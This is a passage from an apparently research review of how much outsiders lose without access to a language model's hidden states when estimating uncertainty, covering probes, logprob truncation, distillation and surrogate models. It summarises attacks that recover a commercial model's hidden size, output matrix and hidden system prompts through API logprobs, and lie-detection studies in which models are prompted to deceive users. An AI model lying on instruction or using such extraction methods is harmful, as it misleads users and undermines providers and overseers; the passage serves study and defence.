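How much that matters depends on what one wants to read. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether a picture contained some object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word answer. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture from different signals. One signal was a fixed set of high-scoring logits, two for each layer of the model, or roughly 70. To imitate an API, they also hid every logit outside the top 20 for each question and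 filled the gaps with the lowest visible value. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| What the probe receives | Color of the object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) | Image noise (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer's hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| About 70 logits | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| The same logits, only the top 20 visible | 0.45 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| Only the "Yes" and "No" logits | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
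| No information | 0.12 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Truncation cut accuracy on color by almost half but did little harm to the estimate of image noise. Noise is the closest of the three properties to uncertainty, because the researchers added it to change the models' answers. A top-20 list may therefore preserve more about an answer's reliability than the count of 19 equations suggests, though this is only an analogy because none of these probes predicted whether an answer was right.

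The filled-in values can themselves distort scores. In Ozelim and Zenil's benchmark, 81 runs covering 46 distinct models returned probabilities. In four of those runs, all on locally hosted models, the tokens of interest were missing from the list so often that the scores mostly reflected the filled-in values. Two models with different architectures and sizes got exactly the same score. Requesting longer lists fixed this on local hardware, but commercial providers cap the length, so milder distortion remained in the API results.

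### Why logits do not give the middle layers

Even a complete list of logits describes only the last layer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the layer-20 vector plus everything that later layers added. Those additions depend nonlinearly on the layer-20 vector and also on earlier tokens, so someone who sees only the total can't separate the layer-20 vector from what was added later. A linear probe on layer 20 therefore may have no equivalent among the linear functions of the logits.

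The information a middle-layer probe uses may still be present in the last layer, but it has little use there. Later tokens can draw on a middle layer's vector through attention, whereas the last layer's vector is used only to predict the next token. An estimate of whether a whole answer will be right could therefore fade before the last layer, once the model has used it.

Working from full logits alone would probably hurt mainly the probes trained on graded answers, which did best in the middle layers in Kossen and colleagues' tests. It should hurt their semantic entropy probes less, since those did best near the last layer.

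Outsiders who see only output probabilities may thus lack information that developers can get from hidden states. Developers seem to lose little by probing hidden states alone, without the probabilities. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tested this for probes that judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and found that adding the sentence's probability to a probe on the best layer's hidden states barely helped.

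### What the 2024 extraction papers found

Providers also worry about the equation $z = Wh$ because it lets anyone with enough of a model's outputs work out the hidden size, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. This is possible because all of the model's logit vectors lie in one subspace with as many dimensions as $h$ has entries. The same outputs can be used to recover $W$, up to an unknown linear transformation.

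In March 2024 two groups independently showed that this works on commercial models through ordinary API access. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to that transformation. They also found the exact hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's final matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues put the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 and inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters per token.

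This disclosure is real but limited. In Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has about 525 million entries, roughly 7% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it and no immediate practical consequence of knowing it. Removing the remaining ambiguity in $W$ is also hard. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that for a 70-billion-parameter model, the queries alone would cost over $16 million and known methods would then need thousands of years of computing.

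After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The cheapest versions of the attack combined logprobs with a feature that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Several of the proposed defenses restrict that feature or the combination, so a provider can adopt them and still return logprobs. Both companies still offered logprobs on new models in 2025, more than a year after the papers appeared, so the extraction results are probably not the only reason the newest models return none.

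Finlayson and colleagues (2024) argue that providers should leave this access in place because customers can use it to check on them. If the outputs change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the whole model has probably changed. The owner of a probe would want to know about either kind of change.

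### Distillation and hidden prompts

The second concern is distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" and so gets much of its ability without paying to develop it. Probabilities help train the student because they show how likely each alternative was under the teacher, as well as which one it produced. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) give distillation as a possible reason for withholding full outputs, along with the bandwidth needed to send them. At two bytes per number, the small Llama's logits take up 257 kilobytes per token, compared with 8 kilobytes for its hidden state.

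Distillation does not require logits, however. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defenses against distillation, notes that people who distill through APIs generally work without them. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the gain to a fresh copy of the original model. Truncated lists for the training questions transferred 12% of the gain, full logits transferred 56%, and 2,000 solutions written by the fine-tuned model transferred 96%. On a programming task, the figures were 46%, 44% and 100%, respectively.

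Truncation protected the mathematical skill from a student that saw only logits. But a provider that sells text already gives customers the text, which is more useful to a student than the logits. The experiment used one very small model, and the student had the same starting weights, which makes imitation easier, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

Full logits can also expose private text. Companies often put confidential instructions before the user's question, and those instructions influence every probability that follows. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the logprobs of several consecutive tokens. On Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 51% of the test prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on logprobs.

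### Which concerns apply to which signal

| Concern | Full logits | Activations | One score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | Disclosed | Disclosed by the length of the vector | Not disclosed |
| Final-layer weights | Disclosed up to a linear transformation | Easier to estimate, given the text as well | Not disclosed |
| Distillation | Some help to the student | Probably more help | Little help |
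| Hidden prompts | Often recoverable | Recoverable from the last layer, probably from others | Almost nothing |

The entries for activations are mostly inferred, because no closed model returns activations to test. The inference is strong for the last layer, since full logits and the last hidden state contain almost the same information. Middle layers could disclose more, because a competitor who saw them would know what part of the network computes for each input and could train a copy of that part separately. Providers therefore have more reason to withhold activations than to withhold a few logprobs.

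A single uncertainty score rounded to two decimal places carries at most 6.7 bits per answer, while a hidden state of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 65,536 bits. The scores span one dimension whatever the model's hidden size, so an extraction attack can't work out that size by counting dimensions. Customers could train a model to imitate the score, but that would copy the probe, not the language model behind it. The most plausible misuse is in distillation, where a competitor could use the scores to discard the teacher's doubtful answers before training a student. Anyone can already do some of this filtering without the scores by asking each question several times and keeping the answers that agree.

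A provider that returned a score would still struggle to tell customers from competitors. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting APIs that return scores, notes that legitimate heavy use overlaps with distillation campaigns in the number and kind of queries. An auditor who sends thousands of test questions to check whether the scores are calibrated could look much like someone trying to copy the model.

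## Experiments that vary access to the same model

Researchers can measure what an outsider loses by restricting which parts of an open-weight model a detector can use. They train one detector on the model's text, another on the text and logprobs, and a third that also uses hidden states, then score all three on the same answers. The differences in score show how much each added kind of access helps for that model and task.

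In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment testing whether an auditor could make up for missing access with more data (queries to the model) or more compute (a larger detector). They varied access, data and compute, and trained a detector for every combination. At 64 runs per combination, the tests on language models alone took 71,680 runs.

### Lie detection with eight levels of access

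The language-model experiments tested lie detection, which is related to uncertainty estimation but differs from it. A lie here is a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise gets right, whereas an uncertainty probe mostly has to detect questions the model can't answer. The results are therefore better evidence about which layers carry a usable signal than about how accurate an uncertainty probe would be.

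The transcripts came from four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt, which comes before the user's message, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Each model had at least 5,000 transcripts, covering some 450 statements, and no statement appeared in both the training and the test set.

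At the lowest level of access, the detector received only the question and the reply. The next level added eight numbers that summarize the reply's logprobs, such as their mean and minimum. The other six levels added hidden states one depth at a time, starting 97% of the way through the network and working back toward the input. Each hidden state was an average over the reply's tokens, compressed to 256 numbers. These are the average AUROCs over the four models, with the largest detector:

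| What the detector receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of logprobs | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden state at 97% depth | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also those at 95%, 90% and 80% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Also those at 60% and 20% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Across the experiment, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper one added 0.01 or less. More data did not make up for a lack of hidden layers, since 3,000 transcripts without any gave a lower score (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one (0.92). Mistral was the exception, with 3,000 transcripts and logprobs doing better than 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the four-model average at any level of access. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, detector size changed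 the score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model. Collecting the hidden states for all four models took only 2.4 GPU-hours, so an auditor with access would have needed little compute for the rest of the work.

For this task, a provider could have given users nearly all of the benefit by returning a single late layer. In Llama, 97% depth is layer 78 of 80, close to the final layer that full logits would reveal. Mistral's apparent gain from adding earlier layers was mostly a side effect of the compression. When Goyal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to Mistral's uncompressed vectors, the late layer alone scored 0.994, and adding all the others raised this to 0.997. Uncertainty may be different, since Kossen and colleagues' probes for graded answers worked best in the middle layers.

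The 0.13 probably overstates what an outsider would lose. The text-only detector was very weak. It received only word counts, mixed into 128 numbers, with no word order and no knowledge of the world. In one of the lies, Llama replies that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. An outsider could look that up or ask another language model. Goyal and colleagues treat each score as a lower bound on what an auditor with those resources could achieve. The hidden states may also have given their detector an unfair advantage. They can reflect the system prompt, which the detector did not receive, so it may have partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie.

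### Swapped outputs and group averages

The experiment's other two tasks used small artificial classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers. In one task, a dishonest developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The developer picks a nearby input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same strength, so the false response looks plausible.

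Detectors given only the prediction scored 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the logit raised the average by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that are lost in later layers. Even with access to everything, the average was only about 0.69.

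The remaining task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 in most settings, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so it can be estimated from outputs alone. Similarly, a customer can estimate a language model's overall error rate by grading a sample of its answers. Hidden states are more likely to help identify which particular answers are wrong.

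### Probes against other measures of uncertainty

More direct evidence comes from Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, who tested four small open-weight models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each model wrote an answer and then judged whether that answer was correct. The researchers compared a probe with semantic entropy and with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, which requires logprobs. The probe read the model's activations while it answered and judged itself. The AUROCs were:

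| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.744 | 0.791 | 0.896 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.871 |

The probe beat the better alternative by 0.04 to 0.11, whereas Kossen and colleagues had found that sampling beat their probes. The self-judgement step may explain some of the difference, because the activations then include the model's evaluation of a finished answer, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

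The methods in this comparison also differ in training, not only in access. The probe was trained on graded answers, while P(True) and semantic entropy used none. Anyone can grade a closed model's answers, so an outsider could also train a detector, though with fewer signals as input. A fair test would train both detectors on the same graded answers.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to test whether access to hidden states improves uncertainty estimates. They trained one random forest, which averages many decision trees, on features of the output probabilities, and another on the same features plus hidden states. The tasks were trivia, reading comprehension, translation and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

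Hidden states improved the AUROC in all twelve pairings of model and task, but by only 0.044 on average. The two largest gains, 0.14 and 0.09, were both on Llama 2, whose probabilities were generally the least informative. On Llama 3 the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. A third version, which Liu and colleagues call black-box, took the hidden states from a different open-weight model and often worked about as well. These models are old, but this comparison isolates the value of hidden states for uncertainty more clearly than any other here.

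Dakhmouche and colleagues' results on MMLU show how much the answer depends on the model. There the simplest score is the probability of the chosen letter, which an API that returns logprobs would supply. They compared it with a probe on hidden states, trained on almost 100,000 questions:

| Model | Probability of the chosen letter | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 |
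| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 |

A user with access to logprobs but not hidden states would lose almost nothing on Llama or Ministral but a lot on Qwen. Fitting a correction curve to Qwen's probabilities would not close that gap, because the curve leaves their ranking unchanged.

Results for verbalized confidence have changed the most since the early comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' tests, asking a model how confident it was gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, which made the method nearly useless. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues measured 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash on a mix of safety-related tasks. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the questions differ, but it is out of date to reject verbalized confidence based on 2024 models.

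### Mistakes that repeat in every sample

Sampling misses mistakes that a model repeats every time, and Shi and colleagues measured how much this matters on Qwen3.5-9B. They trained a correctness estimator by adding small adjustable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the frozen model, and compared it with the simplest sampling measure, agreement among five answers. The estimator requires more access than a probe because the adapters change the computation inside the model.

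Overall, the estimator scored 0.728 and agreement scored 0.698, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was wider on two safety-related tasks, 0.730 against 0.616. One was SHADE-Arena, in which the model judges whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 62% of the items, and agreement scored 0.560, barely better than guessing. The estimator scored 0.665, and a hypothetical predictor that knew whether four other answers to each question were right scored 0.900. An outsider who relies on sampling would therefore lose most when the model repeats the same mistake, though internal access recovered only part of that loss.

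The estimator also relied on text that outsiders may not get. When Shi and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning from the estimator's input, the estimator's average score fell by 0.14, which is more than most of the gains from hidden states in Liu and colleagues' tests. Several closed reasoning models return only a summary of their reasoning, or none at all. A comparison of text with hidden states on an open-weight model may therefore include more text than an outsider could get from those closed models.

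### Predicting missed clicks

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. An uncertainty score for such an agent should predict whether the click will miss. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a benchmark that covers 27 methods for producing these scores on four open-weight models and four datasets.

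Trained probes ranked the misses best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and semantic entropy probes were the best method in five of those 12. Hidden-state methods also include density methods, which measure how far a hidden state lies from those seen in training. The best hidden-state method beat the best method based on token probabilities by 0.08 on average, with advantages ranging from zero to 0.145.

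The average is higher than Liu and colleagues' 0.044, but the comparison is less even because it uses the best method in each family, chosen after the scores were known, and because the probes learned from graded clicks that the probability scores did not use. Still, the advantage of hidden states here extends well beyond trivia questions.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

All these scores measure ranking. An outsider who needs a usable probability can also recalibrate a signal with graded answers. A common method is Platt scaling, which turns a raw score $s$ into

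$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

where one fits the two numbers $a$ and $b$ to the grades. Shi and colleagues applied it to six signals from Qwen3.5-9B. Besides ECE they reported the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability $p_i$ and the grade $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
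|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Confidence computed from outputs | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

Before recalibration, the probes had the best Brier scores and the nonlinear probe had the lowest ECE. After recalibration, all four output-based signals had a lower ECE than either probe. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but it led the best output-based signal by only 0.003.

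The ECE result overstates calibration because errors on different datasets can cancel out when the data are pooled. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions in one dataset and 50% in another of the same size. A signal that gives every answer a 70% chance of being correct has a pooled ECE of zero, yet it is off by 20 points on each dataset. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap with three commercial models. Rescaling brought the pooled ECE of the models' output signals down to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within single datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A hospital that asks mostly one kind of question would see an ECE closer to the single-dataset range.

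The Brier score is harder to improve this way, because it also penalizes a signal for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone without access to the hidden states who has graded answers scores almost as well on it as the linear probe. This result comes from one 9-billion-parameter model. The probe read only one layer, so a better probe might have had a larger advantage.

Hidden-state methods can also be poorly calibrated. On one ARGUS dataset, several density methods still had an expected calibration error above 0.40 after recalibration, even though the family ranked errors well. Kumar and colleagues think these methods produce extreme scores that are hard to calibrate from a small set of graded examples.

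Better uncertainty signals also don't guarantee better decisions. Shi and colleagues used the linear probe's confidence to choose between Qwen's answer and the majority answer of a group of people. On one dataset of conversations, this raised accuracy to 48%, compared with 41% for Qwen and 46% for the majority answer. Choosing the correct answer whenever either source had it would have given 62%. Across the eight datasets, no method that used the model's internals consistently beat the better of the two sources.

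### Probes on new kinds of question

A probe can lose much of its accuracy on kinds of lie it was not trained to detect. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors, without retraining, on three such kinds. In the first two, a user announces a harmful purpose, and the model either falsely denies knowing an answer or chooses a different option from its usual one. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

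On the changed options, detectors with full access did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Detectors with only text and logprobs did better, at 0.57 and 0.56. More training data made detectors with hidden states slightly worse. At full access, the average on unseen lies fell from 0.695 with 100 transcripts to 0.668 with 3,000. A plausible reason is that a hidden state is so detailed that the detector learns features specific to the original lies, and extra examples of those lies reinforce them.

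Text-only detectors also did badly on the new lies, so detectors with full access kept an advantage. Goyal and colleagues report both scores for eight pairings of model and lie type, and the full-access detectors scored higher in all eight, by 0.13 on average. But the text-only detectors averaged just 0.54, which is close to guessing.

Liu and colleagues trained uncertainty estimators on trivia and tested them on reading comprehension, then did the reverse. Scores fell by about 0.03 on average with hidden states and by about 0.02 without them. The advantage of hidden states shrank from 0.013–0.032 to 0–0.011 on Gemma and Llama 3, but stayed at about 0.08 and 0.14 on Llama 2. On unfamiliar questions, an outsider with full output probabilities for Gemma or Llama 3 would therefore have scored almost as well as someone with access to hidden states.

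The benefit of white-box access depends on the questions a probe will face in use. An organization that can grade answers from its own work could train a probe on them and get most of that benefit. For an assistant that takes questions on any subject, scores on held-out questions from the training dataset overstate how well the probe will work.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

Only the developer of a closed model can run these comparisons on it. The open-weight models in these comparisons have at most 72 billion parameters, and the direct tests of uncertainty probes on written answers mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion. Frontier models are trained differently, and many reason at length before they answer. Their hidden states could be more informative about errors than those of small models, or their stated confidence could be good enough to make a probe redundant.

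Even among open-weight models, the benefit of access varies too much to apply one model's figure to another. In the lie-detection task, full access added 0.21 to the text-only score for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma, with the same data and detector size. On MMLU, the benefit of a probe ranged from 0.002 to 0.18.

ARGUS offers a partial check, because Kumar and colleagues also tested three closed models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could use only the eight methods that work without internal signals. For each model and dataset they ranked the methods by AUROC, then compared rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

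$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. If one model ranks four methods 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, every difference is one place and $\rho$ is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones average 0.

The correlation between method rankings for the largest open-weight model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and those for the closed models averaged +0.08 over 12 comparisons. It ranged from −0.76 to +0.88, and the confidence interval for the average included zero. The closed models' rankings also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.13 on average, so the low figure isn't evidence of a special divide between open and closed models. Rankings of only eight methods are also noisy when the methods' scores are close.

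The +0.08 means that an outsider can't safely choose a text-based method by trying the candidates on an open-weight model first. On the same dataset, stated confidence predicted missed clicks with an AUROC of about 0.96 for Gemini, but between 0.52 and 0.65 for Claude, depending on how the researchers asked for it. The eight shared methods include no probes, so the +0.08 isn't evidence about whether probes would work on closed models.

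## Whether a model's own hidden states hold information that another model lacks

Liu and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates for a target model often stayed about as good when they replaced its hidden states with those of a different open-weight model. If this is true in general, someone without access to the target can run each question through a downloaded model, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and get estimates nearly as good. Access matters more if the target's hidden states contain privileged knowledge, meaning information about the target's own correctness that is missing from another model's hidden states for the same question. Researchers can test for this directly when both models are open, by comparing a predictor built on the other model with one built on the target.

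### Two large models predict each other's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Each predictor learned from roughly 10,000 graded answers, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target's answer was right. In one version the predictor saw the target's full answer. In the other it saw only the question and had to forecast. The AUROCs were:

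| Target | What the predictor saw | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3-70B | Question only | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3-70B | Question and answer | 0.788 | 0.875 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the material, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. Hiding the answers removed most of that advantage, and the two models then predicted correctness almost equally well. They conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

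That conclusion rests partly on accuracy, which is a poor measure here. Without the answers, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%, but guessing "right" every time would also have scored about 78%. The AUROCs are consistent with a small effect. Qwen's AUROC for predicting its own correctness was 0.031 higher than Llama's for predicting Qwen's, while Llama predicted its own correctness slightly worse than Qwen did. Averaged over both targets, the AUROC for self-prediction was about 0.01 higher, which could easily be chance with some 3,500 test questions.

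Results were similar with five smaller models and no training. Qwen3-8B, one of the five, was the best predictor for all of them, and it did worse on its own answers (0.794) than on those of the other four (0.819 to 0.844).

If a model has no special information about its own correctness, a predictor can learn just as well from the graded answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. On average it beat predictors trained on a single target model by 0.041 AUROC, though it was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each of them. It even predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct better (0.867) than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own graded answers (0.835). On two models left out of its training, it did as well as or better than predictors trained on those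 models.

New kinds of question hurt the generalized model's predictions more than new models did. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the generalized model's ECE to 0.031.

All these predictors are fine-tuned language models, so the comparisons show how well a model can learn to judge itself, but not how much a probe could extract from the target's unmodified hidden states. Those states may contain information that fine-tuning did not elicit.

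### How agreement between models hides private information

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and mathematics problems from MATH and GSM1K. For each target model, the researchers trained logistic regressions on a hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the model's answer would be graded correct. A "self-probe" used the target's hidden state. "External" probes used the hidden state that one of the other two models, or an embedding model of similar size, produced for the same question.

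On the full test sets, the self-probes for Llama and Qwen did no better than the best external probe. Gemma's self-probe was ahead by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best external source for predicting the other two models. Its lead could therefore come from generally better representations of the questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this test could not detect privileged knowledge even if it existed. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An external probe can therefore predict the other model's correctness well by predicting when the model it reads will be right.

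Suppose a target model and another model answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is right alone on 10. In an extreme case, an external probe detects perfectly when the other model is right but has no other information about the target. It then predicts the target's grade correctly only on the 80 questions where the models agree. A self-probe that is correct 80% of the time on every kind of question also gets 80, so the two probes score the same on the full test. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the self-probe gets 16 right and the external probe gets none.

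The researchers therefore scored the probes again on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but still trained them on all the questions. An external probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect when its own model was right and then predicted the opposite for the target.

### A small gap on facts and none in mathematics

On the disagreements, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. The paper summarizes the advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

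$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{ext}}}{1 - A_{\text{ext}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{ext}}$ are the two AUROCs, averaged over layers. A further test added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible external source. In that test, the raw gains for the three smaller targets were between 0.015 and 0.034, and two of the nine gains, both on Mintaka, were no longer statistically significant.

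These figures also imply that the self-probes were weak. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, so the external probe must have scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation puts all nine self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57. Using the best layer instead of the average raises the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the self-probes still reach only 0.53 to 0.59. The privileged knowledge appears to be real, but on the questions where it matters most, a probe with access to it does only slightly better than guessing.

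The test also puts external probes at a disadvantage by design. In the example of 100 questions, the external probe fails on every disagreement because it follows the other model's success, and disagreements are by definition the questions where the two models' results differ. Real external probes are less extreme, but this effect may account for some of the measured gap. The gap is therefore evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but it does not measure how much an outsider loses over all questions. The full test sets are a better guide to that loss, which was close to zero on them.

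In mathematics, the self-probes had no reliable advantage, even on problems where the two models disagreed. On GSM1K the external probes often did much better, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems. Ashuach and colleagues think the structure of a mathematics problem determines how hard it is, and any capable model can detect that structure. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends more on its own training.

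The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe had no advantage in the early layers. The advantage appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts. An interface that returned one late hidden state would therefore probably provide the information that gives the self-probe its advantage.

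Anthropic researchers used an early form of the disagreement test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on different data, then taught each to estimate how likely it was to know an answer. On TriviaQA, each model gave noticeably higher estimates for the questions that only it got right than for those that only the other got right.

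### Why the disagreements matter in practice

A surrogate is most likely to mislead on questions that only it or only the target answers correctly. In the example, the external probe would flag ten correct answers, which wastes a reviewer's time. It would also pass ten wrong answers as safe because the surrogate has facts that the target lacks. For instance, a hospital's surrogate might handle a particular drug interaction correctly when its target does not. The surrogate's hidden states would then suggest that the question is easy, even though the target's answer needs checking.

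A good average score does not rule this out, because even the extreme probe in the example gets a respectable score on a full test set when the two models agree 80% of the time. Someone who validates a surrogate should separately report its score on the cases where the models disagree, which requires only the graded answers of both models.

In daily use, answers aren't marked right or wrong, but an outsider can still compare the two models' answers. If the models give different answers to a factual question with one right answer, at least one model is wrong, and the surrogate's confidence is a poor guide to which. Finding these cases for a person to review takes one extra model answer per question. This check misses cases where both models make the same mistake.

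### How much of a probe's score is question difficulty

External probes can work only if the question itself contains a lot of information about whether a model will fail. To measure how much, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 the size of Llama 3 8B. The encoder is too small to store many facts, but it can represent a question's topic and form. A classifier on the encoder's output predicted Llama's errors on six datasets with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83, without using any information from inside Llama.

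Some of this comes from the kinds of shortcut that Kossen and colleagues described: topics where the model is weak, and yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess correctly. Seo and colleagues removed the yes-or-no questions from some datasets and split others so that training and test questions came from different subject areas.

| Dataset | Small encoder | Probe on Llama's hidden states | Difference |
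|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, most of the probe's apparent skill came from information in the question. Removing this shortcut lowered the scores of both the probe and the small encoder but doubled the probe's lead. On Explain, where the answers are long, the lead shrank. The leads in the table are larger than those of Ashuach and colleagues because the small encoder extracts much less from the text than another 8-billion-parameter model does. They therefore overstate what an outsider with a good open-weight model would lose by not having access to the hidden states.

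Seo and colleagues also found that output probabilities can carry much of the information specific to the model. They told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities at the first token. On ParaRel with new subject areas, this method scored 0.731, better than the probe's 0.703. A customer whose API returns logprobs would have had access to those probabilities.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes a more general argument that high probe scores may reflect only difficulty. The right and wrong answers that AUROC pairs up can belong to the same question or to different ones, so the overall score is a weighted average,

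$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda A_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in such a pair the same value, so its $A_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5. Most datasets contain one answer per question, which makes $\lambda$ zero. A probe can then score highly just by recognizing hard questions.

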